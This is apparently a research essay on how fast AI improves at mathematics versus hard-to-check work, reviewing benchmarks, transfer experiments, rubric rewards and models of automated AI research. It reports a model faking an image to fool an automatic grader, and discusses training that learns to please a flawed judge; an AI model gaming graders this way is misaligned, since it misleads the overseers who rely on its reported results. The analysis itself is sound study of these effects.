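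A better answer to Marcus is to test released models in other subjects. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced the August results, and OpenAI released the model in September, so outsiders could try it in any field. Epoch AI found that it led in mathematics but not in software engineering, where answers can also be checked. It set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the equivalent index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

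First Proof (2026) found a similar mismatch in its third round, held in October. In May, Epoch AI had found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by about four months on general benchmarks. But a system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, got none of the ten problems right. Reviewers thought it generally weaker at this work than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was at least six months older. If general ability determined mathematical ability, the gap in mathematics should have been much smaller.

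Marcus had called Astra impressive when it came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he discusses its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar, game-like environments. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a special software adapter. Marcus still expected it to do best in fields where answers can be checked, and called the robustness of its abilities the key question. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that Astra can do more than mathematics, but this test is also scored automatically.

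Outsiders could not run such tests on the October model because OpenAI had not released it. An independent group of mathematicians advising the company had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused, saying it needs these tests to develop tools for scientists.

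### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many areas, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook.

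The declaration mainly warns of harm to mathematics, but it also matters for measuring progress. If AI can solve problems without producing the insight that used to come with a solution, the number of solved problems no longer measures what it did when people were solving them. This is another example of Goodhart's law, this time across a whole field. A forecaster who uses that number to measure general scientific ability may be extrapolating something much narrower.

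Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions. Their proofs are often cryptic and full of unnecessary complications, even when they contain important new ideas. First Proof's reviewers graded both skills. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built on Astra, solved nine and cited earlier work adequately in seven, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition.

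So models are further ahead at the part of mathematics that is easier to check, as sceptics would expect. But the reviewers also found that citation had improved substantially since the previous round, which fits the view that hard-to-check skills improve too, only later. Clear exposition may follow the same pattern. Cohn notes that people's proofs often start out messy too, and that mathematicians work hard to clean them up before publishing.

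How much the lack of understanding matters also depends on the field. Patients would benefit from a drug that AI designed even if nobody could explain why it worked. In mathematics, Cohn argues, people need understanding to use an answer or to realise that they asked the wrong question.

### What the results do establish

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's best results in mathematics an "existence proof". These results show that a machine can make highly significant contributions to research, and later failures in other fields would not change that. The October release adds that it can do so in many areas of mathematics, mostly by proving general statements and usually at modest cost. Even allowing generously for errors, the release's hundreds of results are far too many to attribute to a few lucky problems.

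Mathematical results also show that a limit on current models may not apply to later ones. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and estimated that it would never solve more than half the problems, however many times it was run. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that repeated runs of all of them would level off below 70%. GPT-6 Astra later solved almost all the problems in the hardest tier, though the estimates may well have been right for the earlier models.

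The mathematical results don't show how fast AI improves at other work. A solve rate of 6% on OpenAI's list would be as compatible with rapid progress in law and medicine as with no progress.

### A test that would separate the two views

FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof already have most of what a fair test needs. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI fixes the problems in advance, gives every model the same budget, allows no human help and counts every failure. First Proof shows how to grade work that a program can't score. Thirty experts judged anonymised answers, and wrong answers lost points, so giving no answer scored better than giving a wrong one. The organisers published the costs, logs and referee reports. However, both tests cover only mathematics.

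A test of the two views would need a second set of tasks from fields where answers are hard to check. First Proof uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. For tasks that are merely slow to check, organisers could similarly use finished clinical trials or product tests whose results are still secret. Where experts disagree, a panel could grade answers from models and human professionals without knowing which were which. The organisers would have to register both sets of tasks before anyone ran a model on them, and publish every attempt.

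Both sides agree that AI is worse at hard-to-check work today, so the comparison should be between rates of improvement. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), suit this better than percentages because they have no maximum. Suppose that over two years a series of models improves from a 50% success rate to 80% in mathematics, which multiplies the odds by four, and that it starts at 5% on hard-to-check tasks. Its success rate on those tasks would reach about 17% if the odds also rose fourfold, but only about 7% if the logarithm of the odds rose a quarter as much as in mathematics.

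| Number of hard-to-check tasks | Solved at the start | Solved after two years, equal progress | Solved after two years, a quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | about 2 | about 1 |
| 200 | 10 | about 35 | about 14 |

With 200 tasks, chance would typically shift these results by about five, so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart, but ten tasks would be far too few. Similarly, the two extra problems that Astra and ProofCouncil each solved in First Proof's third round could be due to luck or a slightly easier set of problems.

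The organisers would need new tasks in each round, because developers could train on the old ones. They should therefore run the oldest models on every new set too. If those models did worse than before, the new tasks would be harder, and a lower score for the latest model would not mean that progress had slowed.

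## How fast AI improves where answers are hard to check

Measuring how fast AI improves at hard-to-check work requires giving successive models the same tasks and grading them by the same standard. Several groups have tried this since late 2025. Most made the work partly checkable to get consistent grades, for example by writing a rubric or comparing the work with a professional's version. Their results therefore apply best to work whose quality experts can agree on.

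### Freelance projects

The steepest rise is on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data reports (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators then compare its work with the original. The agent succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and their agreement rate is 94.4%.

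So no program can grade these projects, but human graders rarely disagree about them. The freelancer's version also works as a partial answer key. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

The table gives the best score at three dates, along with the odds of success.

| Date | Best agent | Success rate | Odds of success |
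|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 0.026 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 0.19 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 0.70 |

The odds rose 27-fold in just over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months, and growth did not slow in the second period. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

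Some of the rise is due to better conditions for the agents. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents also had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved it or the money ran out. The size of these changes' effect is unknown. The starting figure of 2.5% is also imprecise, because it represents only about six projects.

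METR's time-horizon measure can't be applied to this index, because models do no worse on the projects that took people longest. Current models can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. AI's progress on the index therefore can't be expressed as a project length, such as "20-hour freelance projects", or compared directly with METR's software trend.

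A high score also wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

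### Legal work graded by AI

Todd's main evidence on law is a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. He writes that GPT-5.4 completed none of the benchmark's tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

The March date can't be when anyone ran the test, because Harvey announced the benchmark on 6 May, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB*. The two scores also come from different versions of the benchmark. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which reports the November results, warns that they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, and Vals AI had fixed several technical problems, including one that made a run fail when the model's working text grew too long.

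In each task, an agent must produce legal documents from a set of files. Experts wrote more than 75,000 criteria for about 1,200 tasks, or roughly 60 per task. Two language models check the work against these criteria, and the agent completes the task only if the work meets all of them. Because legal memos are graded against a checklist, the result shows whether the advice would have served the client well only where the experts included criteria for that.

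The all-or-nothing rule makes progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 60 criteria and a model meets each one independently.

| Criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 9% |
| 99% | 55% |

A model could go from completing almost no tasks to completing one in eleven by meeting 6 percentage points more of the criteria. Real models complete more tasks than this because their mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, the November leader, met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks.

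Comparing models only on the November version avoids the change of rules. GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the tasks and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 16.3%, a large gain for models released within months of each other. But the test has only 120 tasks, so each score could easily be off by three points. The ranking is also odd, because Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the Remote Labor Index, completed 5.0%, while Muse Ember completed 25% at only 12 cents per task. The speed of progress in law therefore depends heavily on which company's models one follows.

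Grading by AI can also exaggerate progress. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human grades of older models, which averaged 3.3%. The judge then gave the newer Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave it 8.3%, so it made a 2.5-fold improvement look about sixfold. People were harder to fool than software when GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude, but a judge had to open the file to notice.

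The automatic judge still ranked the models almost correctly. Harvey's detailed criteria probably make such errors less common, but the two models that grade its tasks are older than most of the models they assess.

### Agreement with an expert on arguments

Philosophy has no answer key and no client to judge the work, so the nonprofit Redwood Research tests whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones, without asking which conclusion is right. Its benchmark, LMCA, has 560 short texts that defend a position in areas such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each of these arguments using a detailed rubric. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' ratings of the same arguments, multiplied by 100.

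Experts don't always agree, so even an ideal model would score only about 85. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the score largely measures how well a model predicts Cooper's judgement.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a broader measure described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Scores on the index have risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about another year, somewhat before early 2028, when Todd forecasts that they will match experts.

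Whether a straight line means that progress here is slower than exponential depends on the units. If a model's ratings consist of the expert's opinion plus random error, a correlation of r corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of r²/(1 − r²).

| Correlation | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.78 |

Each equal increase in correlation multiplies the ratio by 1.7 to 1.85, so a straight line in correlation is close to an exponential in the ratio. Neither unit is obviously the right one.

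Another part of the index, which is easier to interpret, consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, each with a correct answer. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, while models still score well below the maximum on the part that requires an expert's judgement. The two parts cover overlapping subjects, so comparing them is fairer than comparing mathematics with, say, architecture. The comparison shows that models are further ahead on checkable questions, but not by how many months.

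These ratings could also be used to train models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds that simple additional training brings out models' ability to evaluate such arguments, and proposes using that ability to build a reward. If developers do this, scores may rise faster, but it will be harder to tell whether the models reason better or have learned the raters' preferences.

### Research taste

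Three tests of research taste have similar names but give very different impressions. In the first, a model has to get a better result on a machine-learning problem, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent does all the programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight such problems, with at least two experts per problem.

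The main measure is the amount of computing the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the amount a model needs to match it. If the expert needed 40 hours on a particular chip and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this measure has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before.

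The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The two rates are compatible because the last improvements to a result usually take the most computing. Suppose an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that ends with 95 points after 40 hours scores 0.5 on the computing measure, and one that ends with 100 scores 1, so a 5% better result doubles the score. Over a year, a doubling time of 3.0 months means a 16-fold improvement and one of 14.6 months means a 1.8-fold improvement, so a forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses.

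TasteVal is also easier to check than a test of research taste might sound. Scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes, and the models can see their scores as they work. They don't have to choose the problem, which may be the most important part of research taste and is far harder to grade. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions.

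One of their experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of checkability. They hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress.

| | With scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement between the two | 8-fold | 9.5-fold |

Both models did much worse without scores, but the newer one improved on the older one by about the same factor with or without them. This is consistent with a constant lag, which would be three to four months at the current doubling time. However, with only four problems, even the drop in performance is not statistically significant. The experiment also removed only the feedback a model gets while working, so it can't show how well models would learn such work if developers had no scores to train them with.

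The second test is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs, for which the researchers were confident in their ratings and gave the two proposals very different scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the researchers' preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and almost all other models, including some of the strongest, were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

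These results include models of different ages, so rapid progress should be visible. But each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which could hide a rise from 50% to 60%. Early improvement is also hard to see when most models score near chance, for the same reason that coarse scoring hides early progress on other tasks.

For the third test, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected moments when an AI agent could have gone one of two ways on a programming or research task, and later events showed which was better. In their paper, *The Tasteful Agent*, models have to choose between the two options without seeing those events. Each question is asked with the options in both orders, and the model has to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7% on the 502 questions. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the deciding fact was already visible, but 21.0%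 when it would emerge only after substantial further work.

More reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Longer reasoning is one of the main ways models have improved at mathematics, so this result suggests that it may help less on tasks whose results arrive late. But the eventual outcomes also provided training labels, which Pan and colleagues used to improve a model's choices on tasks it had not seen. Waiting for outcomes is slow, but it can let developers train models on matters of taste.

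### Fiction and readers' choices

Creative writing is probably the least checkable skill that is measured regularly. On the website Text Arena, people read two models' writing side by side and pick the one they prefer. Todd reports steady improvement among the best models, apart from a brief decline with Claude Opus 4.8.

Such comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players. A model rated d points above another should win a share of

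1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means that readers prefer it 64% of the time. A steady rise in points means that the odds of beating any fixed older model grow exponentially. The scale has no maximum, which makes it good for detecting a slowdown. But the comparisons are between models, so the ratings don't show how close any of them is to a good novelist. They also reward whatever wins a quick choice between short texts.

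Book sales are one measure of longer works. According to Todd, about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. But these figures imply that these books earn less than half as much as other books on average, and the growth partly reflects how much easier books have become to produce. Neither measure can establish whether AI's fiction is improving more slowly than its mathematics.

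### Easy questions that models still get wrong

AI also improves slowly on some tasks whose answers can be checked. In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

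Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text, since more reasoning doesn't necessarily correct a misread picture.

These questions have definite answers, so a lack of checks doesn't explain the errors. Poor vision may explain some of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual. Among early failures there, Scale Labs found problems such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. If poor vision is holding models back on the index, better vision would raise their scores quickly, and slow progress in architecture or animation wouldn't be evidence about hard-to-check work in general.

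The drop from about 97% to 86% also shows how benchmarks can overstate how reliable models are. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five of five tries right 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, which hides how badly it sometimes does.

### Vulnerabilities, chess engines and matrix multiplication

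Progress can differ greatly between checkable fields. In METR's August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the sharpest contrast is between software vulnerabilities and the seven series of optimisation records, even though a computer can check most of those records.

Reported vulnerabilities have risen sharply across many software projects. The widely used program cURL had 9 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft was on course for about two and a half times its 2025 total. In October, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

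The importance of these discoveries has grown less than their number. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities found was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks was 10% higher. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so that second number could still rise. For now, the count of vulnerabilities seems to overstate the acceleration, as a count of new theorems might.

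By contrast, AI has contributed to two of the seven optimisation records, both for training small AI models quickly. An AI system cut the record for training one image classifier by about 23%, to roughly two seconds, but people had made improvements of similar size before. In Stockfish, the chess engine, METR found a single change credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6% faster without a measured gain in playing strength. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 8 to 13% in each of the three years before.

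One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has changed greatly since August. Six human improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's October result lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. METR was right that the record showed no acceleration when it looked, but that trend did not predict the change over the next two months.

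This result is also closer to mathematics than to tuning a chess engine, since it required a new proof. The other six series depend mostly on adjusting and testing programs. METR offers four possible reasons why AI has accelerated some kinds of discovery more than others.

The first is money, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Companies are spending heavily to find vulnerabilities, partly out of fear, and in April Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. But METR mentions a research group that improved the records on five optimisation problems in January for very little money, so a small budget doesn't always prevent progress.

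Some problems may also suit language models better than others. Software contains an enormous amount of code that no expert has examined closely, and a flaw anywhere in it counts as a discovery. An improvement to Stockfish has to beat a program that people have been refining for more than a decade. If this is the main reason, AI should progress quickly where much of the material is unexamined, and more slowly where people have already tried hard to improve a single number. The matrix multiplication result is an exception, because mathematicians had worked on that exponent since 1969.

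Secrecy could hide progress on some of the records. AI companies have good reasons not to publish better ways of training models, and Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with building advanced language models. That might explain the two training records, but not chess, where a company would have little to lose by publishing a stronger engine.

Poor data can make growth look flatter than it is. Gurobi reports its speed only once a year, and nobody has set a record in the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, since October 2023. The Stockfish data don't have this problem, because a third party plays every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent. Stockfish has improved steadily without accelerating, which is the best evidence in METR's note that an easy, precise check is not enough for AI to speed up a field.

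### Constant lag, slower rate or lower plateau

A comparison with mathematics gives some evidence that AI improves more slowly where answers are hard to check. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, the odds of success rose more than 700-fold in the 14 months to September 2026, doubling about every month and a half. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance work, they doubled every 2.6 months. At that rate, the FrontierMath score would have reached about 68% instead of 97.6%.

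But the odds also depend on how varied the tasks are. When all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most. The freelance projects range from audio editing to engineering drawings, so a model masters them one kind at a time. This variety may explain part of the difference in speed. Both tests also changed during the period, since Epoch AI revised its problems and the freelance agents got larger budgets.

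*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for broad progress. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks, taken from the US government's list of what people do in their jobs. Ability mostly rose continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, but tasks did not have to be checkable to be included. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the scope claim, in which skills outside the checkable fields barely improve.

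The size of the lag is less certain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each pass about 43% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, and about 21% of the freelance projects. If the two sets were equally difficult, that gap would equal only about four months of progress at the recent pace. They probably aren't, and we can't tell from a single comparison whether the gap is growing.

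| Measure | What makes it partly checkable | Period | Pattern so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A professional's finished work | 1 year | Fast, no slowdown |
| Harvey's legal tasks | About 60 criteria per task | Months | Rising, but uneven between companies |
| LMCA | Experts' ratings and a rubric | About 3 years | Steady rise |
| TasteVal | A program scores the result | 3 years | Fast in computing saved, slow in final results |
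| TASTE | Researchers' agreed preferences | One round of testing | Mostly near chance |
| Creative writing on Text Arena | Readers' choices | Several years | Steady rise |

None of the series that cover more than one round has levelled off, so there is no direct evidence yet for a lower plateau. But a plateau would be hard to detect with these measures. Ord expects AI to level off near the ability of the best people, and on most of them it hasn't reached that level. The LMCA score has to flatten near 85 even if models keep improving, because it only rewards agreement with human experts. Models have passed the experts on TasteVal, but a program scores its results, so this doesn't contradict Ord.

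Together, the measurements indicate that AI is probably improving at hard-to-check work overall. They best fit a rate of improvement somewhat slower than in mathematics, though a constant lag is also possible. Choosing research directions shows the least sign of progress, but it also has the fewest data.

The Remote Labor Index could soon be more informative. If the odds implied by its best score keep doubling every 2.6 months, that score will pass 80% around the end of May 2027. A second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, so even an excellent model's score may level off somewhat below 100%. If the best score stalled near 50% while scores on checkable professional tasks kept rising, that would be the first real sign that AI levels off at a lower point where answers are hard to check.

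## Whether gains in checkable fields spread to the rest

If AI improves more slowly in fields where answers are hard to check, those fields could still catch up in two ways. Skills that models learn from mathematics and code could transfer to other work, or AI could speed up AI research until someone finds a training method that needs far fewer checks.

### What practice in mathematics does to other skills

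Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one field and testing it on others before and after. This is hard to do with the best commercial models because their training mixes many fields, so the clearest public experiments use small models with downloadable weights.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. The first also improved in other subjects, while the second often lost general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers a model can already produce, so it disturbs less of the model's existing knowledge.

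Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Gains in mathematics can therefore spread to other fields, but this depends heavily on how developers train the model.

Whether gains spread also depends on the kind of practice. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had models invent and solve small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will print, and checked the answers by running the code. Two models with seven billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests without practising any mathematics problems. Other models that practised ordinary programming tasks through RLVR gained only 0.65 points on average.

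Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested for transfer among six checkable fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved easily with training in other fields, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with direct training. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code and science. If this holds more widely, transfer should help more in law, where a great deal of the work is written text, than in running a small business, where much of the work is never written down.

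| Experiment | Practice | Effect on other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics, by reinforcement learning | Gains in several fields |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics, by imitation | Frequent loss of general abilities |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-made programming puzzles | 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics |
| Zhao and colleagues' comparison models | Ordinary programming tasks | 0.65 points in mathematics |
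| Cheng and colleagues | Six checkable fields | Easy gains in three, little in the other three |

Some of these gains may come from abilities the models already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points. With random rewards, it rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out skills from pretraining. Training with random rewards often failed to improve models from other families. The transfer experiments also relied mainly on Qwen models, so their results may not hold for others.

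A more serious limitation is that nearly all the tests of transfer had answer keys. They show that training in one checkable field can help in another, which few sceptics deny. A better experiment would be to train a model on mathematics and have lawyers grade legal memos it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

Even weak transfer from checkable fields would keep other fields improving, as long as it continued. Suppose ability in mathematics doubles every 3.6 months, and another field gets 30% as many doublings through transfer, or one a year. After three years, ability in mathematics would have grown about a thousandfold and ability in the other field eightfold. The other field would be far behind but still growing exponentially.

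### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can also bring a substitute for the check into the hard-to-check field. A *rubric* breaks the vague question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that a language model can judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues did this for medicine and science. A strong model wrote a list of criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer, and gave each criterion a weight. A judge model then decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was

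reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: telling the patient to seek emergency care (weight 5), explaining the warning signs (weight 2), and avoiding jargon (weight 1). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores 6/8, or 0.75. The training program can use this number just as it uses the 1 or 0 from a mathematics checker, and can learn more from it because two imperfect answers can get different scores.

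On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version of reinforcement learning with rubrics did up to about 30% better in relative terms than training with a judge that gave one overall score. Rubrics therefore extend reinforcement learning beyond strict answer keys. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to cover the points that rubrics tend to contain. The method also works best where experts can list in advance what a good answer needs. A rubric for an original research agenda is much harder to write, because the agenda's best feature may be something no one thought to list.

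### Learning to please the judge

A judge that is right most of the time can still be a poor target for training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large model's scores as the truth, in place of human preferences. They then trained smaller judges to imitate the large model and used the smaller judges' scores to select answers. In the simplest version, they generated many answers to a question and kept the one the small judge scored highest.

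As the selection became stricter, the small judge's score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell. For this method, it closely followed

true score = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The number α reflects how useful the judge is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. A judge with half that β would allow a peak of 5, at a d of 10.

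The answer a judge scores highest is usually good when it is picked from a few ordinary answers, but as the number of answers grows into the thousands, the top answer is increasingly likely to have scored well because of a flaw in the judge. With larger judges, the true score peaked higher but still eventually fell.

This is a plausible way for AI to reach Ord's lower plateau. Training would improve legal memos until the model had learned all it could from the judge, after which more training would make them worse. Developers can then have lawyers rate the new memos and retrain the judge on those ratings. Each round would raise the plateau, at a speed that depends on how quickly lawyers find the judge's mistakes. But new ratings won't correct a mistake that the lawyers share.

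### When AI does AI research

A better way to train models might remove the problem. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If full automation comes, gains in checkable fields could spread to the rest. If experiments on learning algorithms are as easy to check as Todd thinks, AI could become very good at them and find an algorithm that learns from scarce or delayed feedback.

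Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a simple model in which the speed of this process depends on two opposing forces. Better AI increases the amount of research done, but each further improvement takes more research because the easiest ideas are found first.

In the model, AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. At first the hardware can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Whether progress then fades or accelerates depends on how many papers each further doubling needs. Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before in the fading loop below, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating loop.

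| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading | Months, fading | Papers needed, accelerating | Months, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both loops. The first four doublings take about 16 months in the fading loop and five and a half months in the accelerating one. The accelerating loop would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, growth would be exponential, with a doubling every two months.

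Forethought describes the balance with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The fading loop in the table has an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating one about 1.7.

Software can still improve quickly when the feedback loop is weakening. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

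### Is the feedback strong enough?

Past human research can be used to estimate r because it should face the same shortage of easy ideas as automated research. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning and scheduling, and 0.8 for computer chess. The chess estimate implies that gains from automated research on chess engines would fade, even though the engines are easy to test.

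Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. But these estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing, which let them run larger experiments. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. Within that range, the loop could either fade quickly or accelerate quickly.

Shortages of computing power might matter less than they seem. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Greater efficiency can also shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company can train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

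*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a constraint that Forethought's basic model leaves out, the *generation time* between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which seems very unlikely when training runs take months.

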